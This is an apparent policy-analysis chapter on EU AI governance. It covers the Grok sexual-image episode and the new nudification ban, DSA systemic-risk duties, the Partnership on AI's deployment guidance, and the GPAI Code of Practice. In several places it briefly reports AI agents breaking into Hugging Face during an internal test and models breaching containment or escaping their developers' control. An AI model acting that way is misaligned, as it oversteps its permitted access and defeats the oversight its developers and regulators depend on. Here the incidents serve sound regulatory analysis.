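Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations in January, and several countries blocked Grok, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The AI Act, however, had no rule that clearly applied, because its list of prohibited practices did not include making sexualised images.

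The package of amendments to the AI Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025, before the episode, did not include a ban. The member states added one in their negotiating position of March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Parliament adopted the package in June by 423 votes to 57, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without explicit consent. A provider breaks the rule in either of two situations:

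- It puts a system on the market for the purpose of making such material.
- Its system foreseeably and reproducibly makes such material without significant technical modification, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this and to correct misuse.

A business or other deployer breaks the rule only if it uses a system for that purpose. The Act does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional ends as deployers, so criminal law has to deal with most individuals who request these pictures.

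The test does not depend on compute, benchmark scores or the number of users. The text includes capabilities among the features that can make the forbidden output foreseeable, but a regulator only needs to establish that the system can produce that output. A hobbyist's app built on a model from 2022 and a frontier developer's newest product face the same rule. The preamble adds that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. It lists measures they could take, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse.

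Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is more than twice the maximum for a developer that neglects the systemic risks of a frontier model. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two amounts applies, so a firm with €1 million in turnover risks at most €70,000. The law therefore imposes the same duty on everyone but scales the penalty to the size of the firm, which is a simple way to make a universal rule proportionate.

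For pictures of adults, the ban is much narrower than the abuse in the Grok episode. It excludes partly nude pictures that show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity, so it does not cover a picture in which Grok has put a woman in a bikini. Only 42 per cent of the abusive conversations that Fontana and colleagues found involved removing clothes or increasing nudity, and some of those may not have gone far enough to fall under the ban. Legislators had a reason to draw the line there, since a ban on all revealing clothing would catch shops that let customers try on swimwear virtually, but the ban leaves much of the harassment to other laws.

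It is also unclear whether the ban covers openly released models. The ban applies to AI systems, and under the Act's preamble a model is not a system until somebody adds a component such as a user interface. A developer that publishes only weights could argue that it has not put a system on the market. However, the amending law mentions open-source releases when discussing corrective measures, which suggests that legislators meant the ban to cover at least some of them.

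### Systemic risk in the Digital Services Act

The DSA's heaviest duties fall on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. X is one of these. Article 34 requires them to assess the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. The Act has no single definition of systemic risk. It lists four groups instead:

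- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to civic debate, elections and public security;
- gender-based violence and harm to public health, children, or people's physical and mental well-being.

The AI Act's use of the same term has little in common with this.

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the law classifies | A platform or search engine | A general-purpose AI model |
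| Trigger for the heavier duties | 45 million monthly users in the EU | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or designation |
| Form of the definition | An open list of harms | Three conditions, all required |
| Link to advanced technology | None | The risk must be specific to the most advanced models' capabilities |
| Link to the market | None | Significant impact on the EU market |
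| How the harm spreads | Between a service's users | From a model into the products built on it |
| When a provider can know its tier | Once it has the users | Before training |
| Maximum fine | 6 per cent of turnover | 3 per cent of turnover, or €15 million if higher |

The two laws treat the Grok episode differently because only the AI Act ties systemic risk to advanced technology. Under the DSA, sexual images of women and children that spread across X fall into at least three of the four groups of systemic risk. Under the AI Act, a risk is not systemic if it is about as severe in old models as in new ones, and old models can already produce such images well enough to do harm. Hacker and colleagues conclude that the DSA identifies systemic risk better, and they are right about this kind of harm. A platform also stays in the DSA's upper tier for as long as it keeps its users, whatever its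 rivals do, so the "moving target problem" hardly arises.

A count of users can miss victims, who need not use the service. Fontana and colleagues cite a study of 20 undressing websites, most of which presumably have far fewer than 45 million EU users. Sites that small are exempt from the DSA's systemic-risk duties, but the nudification ban applies to them.

When a very large platform contains an AI system, both the DSA and the AI Act apply, and the amended AI Act makes the DSA's risk assessments and audits the starting point. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. Hacker and colleagues criticised the original version of this arrangement because a platform might treat a new model as another feature and assess it separately from the channels that spread its output. They want a joint assessment of what the model can produce and how the platform distributes it.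 Grok's editing tool, for example, would have done less public damage in a private app.

The DSA's duties are effective only if they are enforced. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, questions whether Europe needs more AI rules or should first enforce the ones it has. A case against Meta shows how slow enforcement can be. In April 2024, the European Commission opened proceedings over fraudulent adverts on Facebook and Instagram, some with AI-generated impersonations of public figures. It published its findings in December 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), and they are still preliminary. Over four of Meta's annual assessments, the risk it had identified remained largely unchanged.

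### ChatGPT joins the upper tier

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It is the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Grok instead comes under the DSA as part of X.

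ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, three and a half times the threshold for designation under the DSA. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that many conversations involve no web search and may not be covered by the designation. They see a case for treating the chat function as one of the "related systems" that OpenAI must assess along with search. If the Commission disagrees, OpenAI could have to examine how ChatGPT ranks news sources but not how it talks to a distressed teenager, even though such a conversation seems closer to the DSA's concern with minors and mental well-being.

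The designation also gives approved researchers a right to request data from OpenAI for studies of systemic risk. Such rights matter because companies do not always cooperate. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch into AI-generated sexual images on the platform.

### Tiers based on demonstrated impact

Bommasani proposed requiring providers of high-risk AI systems to name the underlying models in the EU's database. With that information, a regulator could base tiers on the number of high-risk systems built on each model. It could also count the kinds of high-risk use those systems covered, such as hiring, education and policing.

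Counting a model's uses has advantages over measuring its compute. The businesses that use a model would declare it, much as scientists cite earlier papers, so the count would work for open models whose developers cannot see who uses them. It would treat text and image models alike. It would also show when hiring tools share one mediocre model, a danger that neither the compute threshold nor the nudification ban addresses.

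That count would have missed Grok, however, because an image editor on a social network is not one of the Act's high-risk uses. Bommasani acknowledges that his measure leaves out everything below the high-risk category. His other suggestion, adding up the users of every application, would have included Grok.

The EU has also made such a count harder. The Act as adopted does not require providers to name the underlying model when they register. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest. They also cut the information required from providers who claim an exemption from the high-risk category. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) predicts that this cut will make AI systems harder to track.

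A deeper weakness is that impact becomes known only after harm can occur. Bommasani suggests a grace period to give developers who enter the upper tier time to comply, but this does not help the people already affected. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its heavier duties under the DSA will begin more than four years later, whereas Grok's image output grew fourteenfold within days.

The Grok case also points to a partial remedy, which is to base duties on the reach of the platform that carries a model, so that they can apply in time even when the model's own reach would trigger them too late. The impact of Grok's editing tool could not have been measured in advance, but the number of people using X was already known. Article 34 already requires a very large platform to assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks. This approach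 works for a model added to an established service, but not for a new product that builds its own audience, as ChatGPT did.

### Rules for models and rules for uses

Defenders of capability tiers can reply that the tiers were never meant for harms of this kind. When something happens 200,000 times a day, a regulator soon has plenty of evidence and can adjust the rules. For rare and severe harms, the evidence has to come from what a model can do, because a regulator who waits for demonstrated impact will learn of the danger from the catastrophe itself. If an attack with an engineered pathogen had a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, that wait would last a century on average.

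On this view, common harms are easier to tackle where they happen. A legislature can target the forbidden use and the platforms that spread the results, without burdening developers whose models nobody misuses in this way. Common harms also require different duties. Securing a model's weights against foreign spies doesn't protect a woman whose neighbour wants to turn her photograph into a nude image, but filtering the model's output can help.

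The reply is largely correct. Lowering the compute threshold would have done little to prevent the Grok episode. xAI also trains large language models that are probably above the 10^25 threshold already, and the upper tier's duties are aimed at other dangers. But if capability tiers were abolished because they failed to prevent it, no developer would be obliged to check before release whether a model can help with weapons.

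Still, the reply assumes that the rules on uses and platforms exist and work. In January 2026 the ban did not exist, and X had been subject to the DSA's heaviest duties for more than two years. Legislators tend to ban a use only after it has hurt many people, and a ban may then have little effect. Fontana and colleagues cite research finding that a new American law did not suppress activity on three forums where people make these images. They also cite an audit in which X had removed no images three weeks after they were reported as non-consensual nudity, although it quickly removed images reported for copyright infringement.

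So the episode is evidence against two features of the AI Act more than against capability tiers in general. One is the definition of systemic risk, which excludes a harm that spread through a whole society in days. The other is that providers in the lower tier have no duty to assess risk. The nudification ban partly corrects the second, because a provider of an image generator now has to find out whether its product will generate nude images of real people. Even a small firm can afford to run a few hundred test prompts, which would reveal a good deal.

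Rules on uses work best when they can forbid a particular purpose. When many employers screen applicants with the same flawed model, their purpose is lawful, and each may comply with every rule on hiring. No capability test would detect that they all depend on one model, and that dependence doesn't run through any single platform. Of the triggers discussed here, only a count of what people have built on the model would show a regulator where to look.

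## The Partnership on AI's guidance by capability and type of release

Counting what people have built on a model would also show how many companies stand between its developer and the people it affects. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and civil-society groups, has tried to set out what each of those companies should do. In 2023 it published voluntary guidance that matches a developer's precautions to the model's capability and type of release. It then divided the precautions for openly released models among everyone who handles them.

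### Who wrote the guidance

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, according to its *Progress Through Partnership*. By July 2026 it had more than 150 partners (Partnership on AI, 2026). Companies and charitable foundations fund it. Its *Transparency and Governance* describes two protections against company control: the board must have as many directors from non-profits as from companies, and directors do not decide what individual projects conclude.

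People from more than 40 institutions helped draft the guidance. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* names 15 members of the working group. Eight worked for large AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Five worked for research institutes and think tanks, and two for the Partnership itself. The list includes nobody from a small firm that builds on other companies' models, or from a group representing people harmed by AI. Partnership on AI (2023) released the text for public comment on 24 October, a week before the first international summit on AI safety.

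Although the Partnership on AI includes many developers, the first version of its guidance addressed only them and did not shift the work to other firms. It focused on developers because they had the most influence over everyone else and little guidance of their own.

### Capability and release together

The guidance contains 22 guidelines, each with baseline practices and usually some more ambitious ones. A developer classifies its model on a website and receives the guidelines for its case. There are three types of model:

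- **Specialised** models do one narrow task and offer little scope for misuse. The example is a music generator.
- **Advanced** models include chatbots and image generators, and also narrow models in high-consequence fields such as biology.
- **Frontier** models go well beyond the state of the art, use far more compute than is usual, show unusual powers of self-learning, or can act directly in the world. Any one of these is enough.

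The four types of release are closed development inside the company, research release, restricted access through the company's own interface, and open access, which makes at least the weights public.

ESM3 and Stable Diffusion both belong to the middle type, although both fall below the EU's compute threshold. Under the guidance, the developer considers whether a model could help with a biological attack or produce convincing fake pictures, even if it can do nothing else. This is a better test than the number of operations used in training, but the developer applies it alone and nobody checks the result.

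| | Music generator, restricted access | Music generator, open weights | Frontier model, restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of guidelines | 11 | 10 | 22 |
| Plans before training | None | None | A written plan for testing and managing risk; a forecast of the model's abilities |
| Safety testing before release | By the developer | By the developer | By the developer and by outside evaluators with enough access, computing power and time |
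| Safeguards | Terms of use, filters and usage limits | Safety features that users cannot easily remove, where relevant | Filters, usage limits, identity checks and regular tests of whether these still work |
| After release | Light monitoring, optional | Reading public feedback, optional | Continuous monitoring, incident reports, and criteria for suspending or retiring the model |

The guidance gives no list of precautions for a frontier model with open weights. It recommends that the developer start with a staged or restricted release, and consider publishing the weights only after showing that its safeguards are adequate. Most of the precautions in the table's last row depend on the developer controlling the model, so a longer list of duties would achieve little once the weights are public.

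The music generator has one fewer guideline when its weights are open, although the guidance is supposed to become more extensive as a model becomes more widely available. The missing guideline says that developers should support outside inspection of the model and its training data. Public weights make the model easier to inspect but reveal little about the data, so there was no good reason to drop the guideline.

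The release axis also rests on the assumption that a model is safer while it stays inside the company. That is true of misuse by customers, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face came out of an internal test. In November 2024, Partnership on AI added a separate checklist for frontier models in internal use, one of three checklists that make up its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024).

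### Fifteen measures and four kinds of company

Many of the public comments asked what companies other than the developer should do. The Partnership discussed this at a workshop with GitHub, the software-sharing site, in April 2024. Its *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, published three months later, assigns 15 measures to developers, adapters (who fine-tune a model), hosting services (which make models available) and application developers. Each measure has one or more primary parties, and some also have secondary parties who should support the primary ones.

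Developers have a primary role in 12 of the 15 measures. They are the only party with a primary role in seven of those, including filtering the training data, testing for misuse and releasing the model in stages. All seven are meant to prevent harm, and none are among the five measures for detecting and responding to it. Developers have no role in the other three measures: moderating the models on a hosting service, adding safeguards for a particular use, and penalising users who break the rules.

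So the developer still has the longest list, but its share shrinks after release. The Partnership on AI also maps parties outside these four groups, such as chip makers, suppliers of training data, independent evaluators, app stores and social networks.

### Following one harm along the chain

The Partnership on AI gives the example of non-consensual intimate imagery. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of an image generator, somebody fine-tunes it to make fake nudes of real people, a hosting service lists the new version, a small firm builds an app on it, and a user posts a fake nude of a colleague on a social network.

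| Party | What it can see | What it can prevent or repair | What only it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data and test results; very little after release | Keep sexual images out of the training data; build in filters | Choose what the original model learns and whether to publish its weights |
| Adapter | Its own additional training data | Preserve or strengthen the filters | Decide not to make the undressing version |
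| Hosting service | Uploaded models; also requests and pictures, if it runs them itself | Remove models made for abuse; suspend uploaders | Take the model out of its own catalogue |
| Application developer | Requests and pictures in its app | Refuse requests; close accounts | Block the picture before its user receives it |
| Social network | Posts and how far they spread | Delete the picture; limit sharing | Remove every copy from its own service |
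| Person in the picture | The picture, if it reaches her | Report it | Confirm that she did not consent |

The Partnership's 2024 map ends with users and does not include the last row. That row matters because the other parties often cannot tell an abusive picture from one an adult made of herself.

Each party sees only part of what happens. The hosting service may know that a model is intended for abuse without seeing any picture it made, while the social network sees the picture but usually doesn't know which model made it. Sharing this information is difficult. Pratt and Tanjaya, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, point out that model developers may have no data on how people use their models, while application developers have such data but may be unable to share it because of privacy rules and competition.

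If a user downloads the model and generates an image at home, no company sees the image until somebody posts it. The Partnership on AI accepts that monitoring may be impossible in that case. Spreading duties along the value chain does not solve this problem, so the law has to deal with the user directly.

Grok was different because one company, xAI, trained the model, ran the application and owned the social network. xAI therefore had almost all the powers in the table, and could have refused the requests, closed the accounts and deleted the pictures on its own.

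### Why duties on the developer are not enough

The example of the open image generator supports placing duties on other parties as well as the developer. When many parties share control over a harm, part of the harm comes through copies and products that the developer can neither see nor change. Duties on the developer alone cannot remove that part, but other parties can reduce it.

Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of every 100 abusive pictures come from versions of a model whose filters someone has removed. By perfecting its filters, the developer can prevent at most the other 40. If hosting services then prevented half of the 60 by removing the altered versions, and social networks deleted half of the rest before they spread, 15 would be left.

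Closed models have this problem too. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, told the US AI Safety Institute that a developer's risk assessments and guardrails may not always apply to applications built by others (CDT, 2024). For example, a chatbot that passed its tests as a general assistant may behave differently in an app for teenagers, and the app's maker can find this out more easily than the model's developer.

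A good reply to the argument is that the developer controls whether to publish the weights, and could have prevented every altered copy by keeping them private. A legal duty to keep weights private would put the whole burden on the developer and would work fairly well for new models. But it would not recall the copies people already have, and it would end the research and competition that open models make possible. The argument therefore applies to models that are already public and to those the law still lets developers publish. It is much weaker for a closed product like Grok. It also concerns who should act, and does not by itself give those parties a say in writing binding rules.

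### Blurred responsibility and small firms

If many parties have duties, each can blame another when something goes wrong. The Partnership cites studies in which responsibility falls "through the cracks" of a complex chain, and Pratt and Tanjaya describe "finger-pointing" when nobody has agreed on who should document a model's effects.

The list of 15 measures only partly solves this, because seven of them have two or three primary parties. Sharing a measure does no harm when it is a channel for reporting incidents, since each company can run its own. It is riskier for labelling AI-generated pictures, because the developer and the application developer can each assume that the other has done it. The remedy is to give each party duties that it can fulfil or breach independently. The EU's Code of Practice divides responsibility even within a single company. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation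 in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from the Commission's digital department, explains that a provider must assign four responsibilities for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Rules for the whole chain could be just as specific.

Small firms may lack the staff to do any of this, and Partnership on AI concedes that they can find it hard to develop and maintain safeguards for a particular use. Larger companies can take on some of the work, as Meta does by offering Llama Guard, a free model that other firms can use to filter risky output. A small firm could then have modest duties, such as keeping the developer's safeguards switched on and responding to reports of abuse. Hosting services and social networks can handle the more expensive monitoring, because a few of them serve very many users. Reviewing every model before it goes online would be a heavier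 demand, and Partnership on AI warns that it could turn a hosting service into a publisher.

This answers the objection for firms that want to behave well. The maker of an undressing app could block such pictures but makes its money from them, so free tools will not change its behaviour, though the EU's ban might.

### Guidance without a sanction

A company faces no penalty for ignoring the guidance. The Partnership presents it as a complement to regulation, and Pratt and Tanjaya want lawmakers to consider requiring disclosure where companies' incentives conflict with the public interest.

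There is evidence that legal duties affect what developers report. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) finds that developers report child sexual abuse material, but that nobody outside the companies knows how common other kinds of misuse are. American companies are legally required to report such material when they find it on their services, but have no similar general duty for intimate images of adults.

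Public rankings are a milder form of pressure, and they have produced mixed results. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average fell from 58 to 40 in a year, although the index had also added companies and questions. The largest American developers scored in the middle, and the index's compilers suspect that such companies mainly want to avoid a very low rank. Developers are still willing to sign pledges, and LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (4 December 2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others had agreed to ten more principles.

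Some of the parties can impose sanctions themselves. A hosting service can suspend an uploader's account without waiting for a law. Suspension works less well against people who only download models, because they may not need an account.

### Whether companies followed it

There is no public record of a company adopting the 2023 deployment guidance as a whole. The Partnership's own timeline lists no company that did, though it lists some that took up its other work. Google DeepMind adopted the Partnership's recommendations on the treatment of data workers, and 16 organisations, including OpenAI and Meta, reported on how they had applied its framework for synthetic media.

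The nearest thing to evidence that the guidance changed companies' practices is the 2026 transparency report, which builds on the guidance and covers 13 developers. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) lists the developers, which do not include xAI. The transparency report finds that the leading companies made significant progress in sharing information about how people use their models, and moderate progress in reporting incidents and policy violations. The other companies made only limited progress in reporting incidents. But the report examines four practices after release, a small part of the guidance, and companies had other reasons to improve, including new laws in the EU and California.

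Companies whose staff helped write the guidance have not followed at least one of its baseline practices, reporting a model's environmental impact. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among ten companies that disclose none of the key information on energy, emissions or water. The guidance does state that it does not represent the views of the contributors' employers.

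Rebecca Finlay, who runs the Partnership, said in July 2026 that the field has enough principles and that "what it lacks is proof". In spring 2027, the Partnership plans to open a public record of companies' actions. Companies will supply the entries themselves, and a separate annual report will assess the results.

The Partnership on AI published no revision of the guidance in 2025 or 2026, and the newest item in *Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, its collection of work on the subject, dates from November 2024. The guidance has become dated. In 2023 the ability to carry out commands in the outside world was a reasonable sign of a frontier model, but ordinary coding assistants now do this routinely. Under that test, a developer that offers a modest coding agent would have a frontier model and should at first keep its weights private.

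## Who takes part in the EU's Code of Practice and oversight

Like the Partnership on AI's guidance, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. About a thousand participants contributed to the Code. Since June 2026, a panel of scientists and a forum of outside groups have also advised the officials who enforce the Act. Outsiders therefore have many chances to comment, but they have almost no say in how much risk is acceptable, because the Code leaves that decision to each developer.

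### Drafting the Code

In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright and the other three with systemic risk. More than 1,000 contributors took part, including model providers, small firms, academics, AI safety experts, copyright holders and civil-society groups, according to the Commission's announcement, reprinted in the European Office of Cyprus's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

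The experts published drafts in November and December 2024 and March 2025, and collected comments through surveys, working-group meetings and plenary sessions. Participants had until 30 March to respond to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published on 11 March. The final Code came out on 10 July.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, reports that model providers also attended separate workshops with the chairs. Fifteen American companies were reportedly invited, nearly half of all invitees. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and sources said the organisers never sent them the minutes, despite a commitment to do so. In the ordinary meetings, these organisations had to submit questions beforehand and vote on them, and officials normally considered the top ten. Participants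 could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. Civil-society groups got one workshop of their own after the third draft, where officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

In January 2025, Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. They did outnumber developers, but many civil-society groups relied on one or two people to follow the whole process, and the deadline to request a speaking slot could pass before they had seen the document it concerned. According to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process. Euronews (2025) reports that the US government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code.

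The consultants who helped run the process also had ties to the industry. The French firm Wavestone won a Microsoft partner award while supporting the AI Office, and the think tank CEPS counted Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings and summarised written comments. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that campaigners were preparing a complaint to the European Ombudsman in June 2025. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem.

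The investigation comes from two organisations that campaign against corporate lobbying, and many of their sources are anonymous. The central facts are better supported, because named participants described both the providers' direct access and the single late workshop for civil society. One of them, Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain, also said the arrangement could count as a compromise, because the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all.

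### How discrimination became optional

The Code's second draft divided risks into those that every provider had to assess and those that it could choose to consider. Large-scale illegal discrimination was in the mandatory group. Google and Microsoft asked for its removal in lobbying papers with identical wording. The third draft made it optional, so providers would have to check for it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to their model's high-impact capabilities. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission to express "great concern", and Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris objected publicly in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (2025).

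The timing suggests that the lobbying worked, but the chairs also had a legal reason for the change. Under the reading of systemic risk that Hacker and colleagues think prevails, the AI Act's definition excludes much ordinary discrimination because older models discriminate too. The companies' request fit this reading of the Act, which made it hard for the chairs to refuse.

The final text partly reverses that change. Its Safety and Security chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), requires a provider to consider five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, when it lists possible systemic risks. The examples include discrimination, loss of privacy and non-consensual intimate images. The provider then decides which of the listed risks are systemic and explains to the AI Office how it decided. It must therefore consider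 discrimination, but it can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind and stop assessing it.

### Who signed

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Meta had already said it would not. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

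Companies that refuse to sign the Code still have to obey the Act, and those that sign can withdraw at any time. This gave providers a strong position during the drafting, since a code without the main developers' signatures would have been of little use. "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke", one civil-society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory. No other group could threaten to make the Code irrelevant by leaving, and the drafting continued after Reporters Without Borders walked out.

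### Four mandatory risks and a limit set by the provider

The Safety and Security chapter is for providers of models in the Act's upper tier. They must always assess four risks:

- **Weapons:** help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model reliably.
- **Cyber offence:** help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
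- **Harmful manipulation:** strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

The Code's list of risks goes beyond what some companies had chosen to cover. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its own framework in 2025, and Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks or manipulation. Both companies signed the Code, so they have to assess these risks for the AI Office.

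For each of the four risks, the provider defines measurable capability tiers, including at least one the model has not reached. For cyberattacks, it might define a first tier for a model that saves skilled hackers time, a second for one that lets beginners carry out serious attacks, and a third for one that can attack well-defended targets without human help. The provider describes the safeguards each tier needs and explains why the remaining risk would be acceptable. It must leave a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model and people can get round safeguards. The provider may not proceed until the remaining risk is acceptable.

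Samwald and colleagues let the provider decide how much risk is acceptable, but require it to justify its decision and to describe "whether and, if so, by what process" governments and other outsiders influence its decisions. A provider can comply by stating that outsiders have no influence. The AI Office receives this justification when the model goes on sale, though it may let the provider send other parts of its report up to 15 business days later. The Office can object and use its enforcement powers, but the provider does not need the Office's approval before release.

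### Outside evaluators

Before release, both the provider's own staff and independent external evaluators must test the model. The external evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the provider, but the provider must give them access, information, time and computing power. Samwald and colleagues say twenty business days is long enough for most tests.

The first of two exceptions covers a model that is at least as safe as a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks and create no materially different danger. The reference model must normally have been through a full assessment, but a model already on the market when the chapter came out also qualifies if there is no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

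The second exception applies when the provider searches early and finds nobody qualified. A public call that stays open for 20 business days can be enough. The provider must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but a provider can also qualify for it by offering terms that put evaluators off. The AI Office should therefore ask who applied and why they were turned down.

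Outsiders have a stronger position after a model is released. The provider must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators, though no particular researcher has a right to be chosen. Those chosen can publish results the provider dislikes. The provider may not retaliate against them if they follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

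These evaluators examine models, but the Hugging Face break-in showed that a company's conduct can matter just as much. METR and Redwood Research agreed not to assess OpenAI's response to the break-in, and the Code's rules on external evaluation would not have required OpenAI to allow such an assessment.

### Incident reports

A provider must send the AI Office an initial report by a deadline that depends on the harm its model has caused, directly or indirectly. The deadline is counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved.

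| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The provider must describe the chain of events, the victims and its own response, and update the report at least every four weeks. It must send a final version, with an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of resolving the incident. This is close to what Arnold and Llerena said officials would need after the Hugging Face break-in, and far more than California requires.

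The provider must also tell users, and firms that build on its model, about any channels for reporting incidents. People harmed by the model can therefore supply information, but this gives them no right to see the provider's report or to learn what the AI Office did with it.

### Commitment 8 and relief for small firms

Commitment 8 concerns responsibility inside the company. DG CNECT published a report on it in October 2026, with a detailed checklist, because the rule on who does what needed the most clarification. A company can meet that rule by giving four jobs to different people:

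| Job | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the supervisory board, or an independent body |
| Ownership | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | An executive with no responsibility for those activities, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

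Separating the second and third jobs matters most, because an executive whose bonus depends on a product launch should not be the only person who judges whether the launch is safe. The company must also give the people in these jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power, and must not punish employees who report systemic risks to the authorities. But the company can give all four jobs to insiders and does not have to include anyone who represents the public.

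Smaller firms may write less detailed reports, give oversight to one board member instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation. They still have to assess the four risks and find evaluators. California's SB 53 exempts developers with revenue below $500 million from having a safety framework. The EU's approach is better designed because it reduces paperwork for small firms while recognizing that their models can still be harmful.

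The Code is proportionate only if the upper tier contains roughly the companies it was written for, and it may make too little allowance for small firms if many of them enter that tier. In a closing statement that Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, the chairs and vice-chairs say they wrote the chapter for only 5 to 15 providers. They warn that the compute threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, and urge the Commission to update it or find another way to limit the duties to the frontier.

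### The scientific panel

The AI Act set up two groups of outside advisers, and the Commission appointed both on 1 June 2026. The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, with at most three from any country, according to the European Commission. Most are academics. They serve renewable two-year terms, sign a confidentiality declaration, and may not be employees or contractors of a model provider, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

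Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. Miles Brundage, who wants auditors to examine companies as well as models, is a member. So are Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung, three of the nine people who led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Their membership gives the panel a good understanding of the Code, but they may have to judge whether their own rules work.

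The panel's one formal power, under Article 90 of the Act, is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the upper tier. The panel must give reasons for the alert. The Commission can then request information, test the model or designate it as upper-tier, but it does not have to act.

So far the panel has worked more informally. It held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping their developers' control. Its members then contributed questions to the information requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. These covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed. The Commission's account of the November meeting mentions no qualified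 alert. None was needed, since the incidents were public and the AI Office was already acting. The power to issue one will matter when the panel sees a danger that officials have missed or would rather not address.

### The advisory forum and the AI Board

The advisory forum is the only formal body in which the Act gives civil society a role. It has 174 members chosen from more than 700 applicants, plus five permanent members, such as the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. The European Commission says the members give opinions when it or the AI Board requests them. The forum has nothing comparable to the power to issue a qualified alert.

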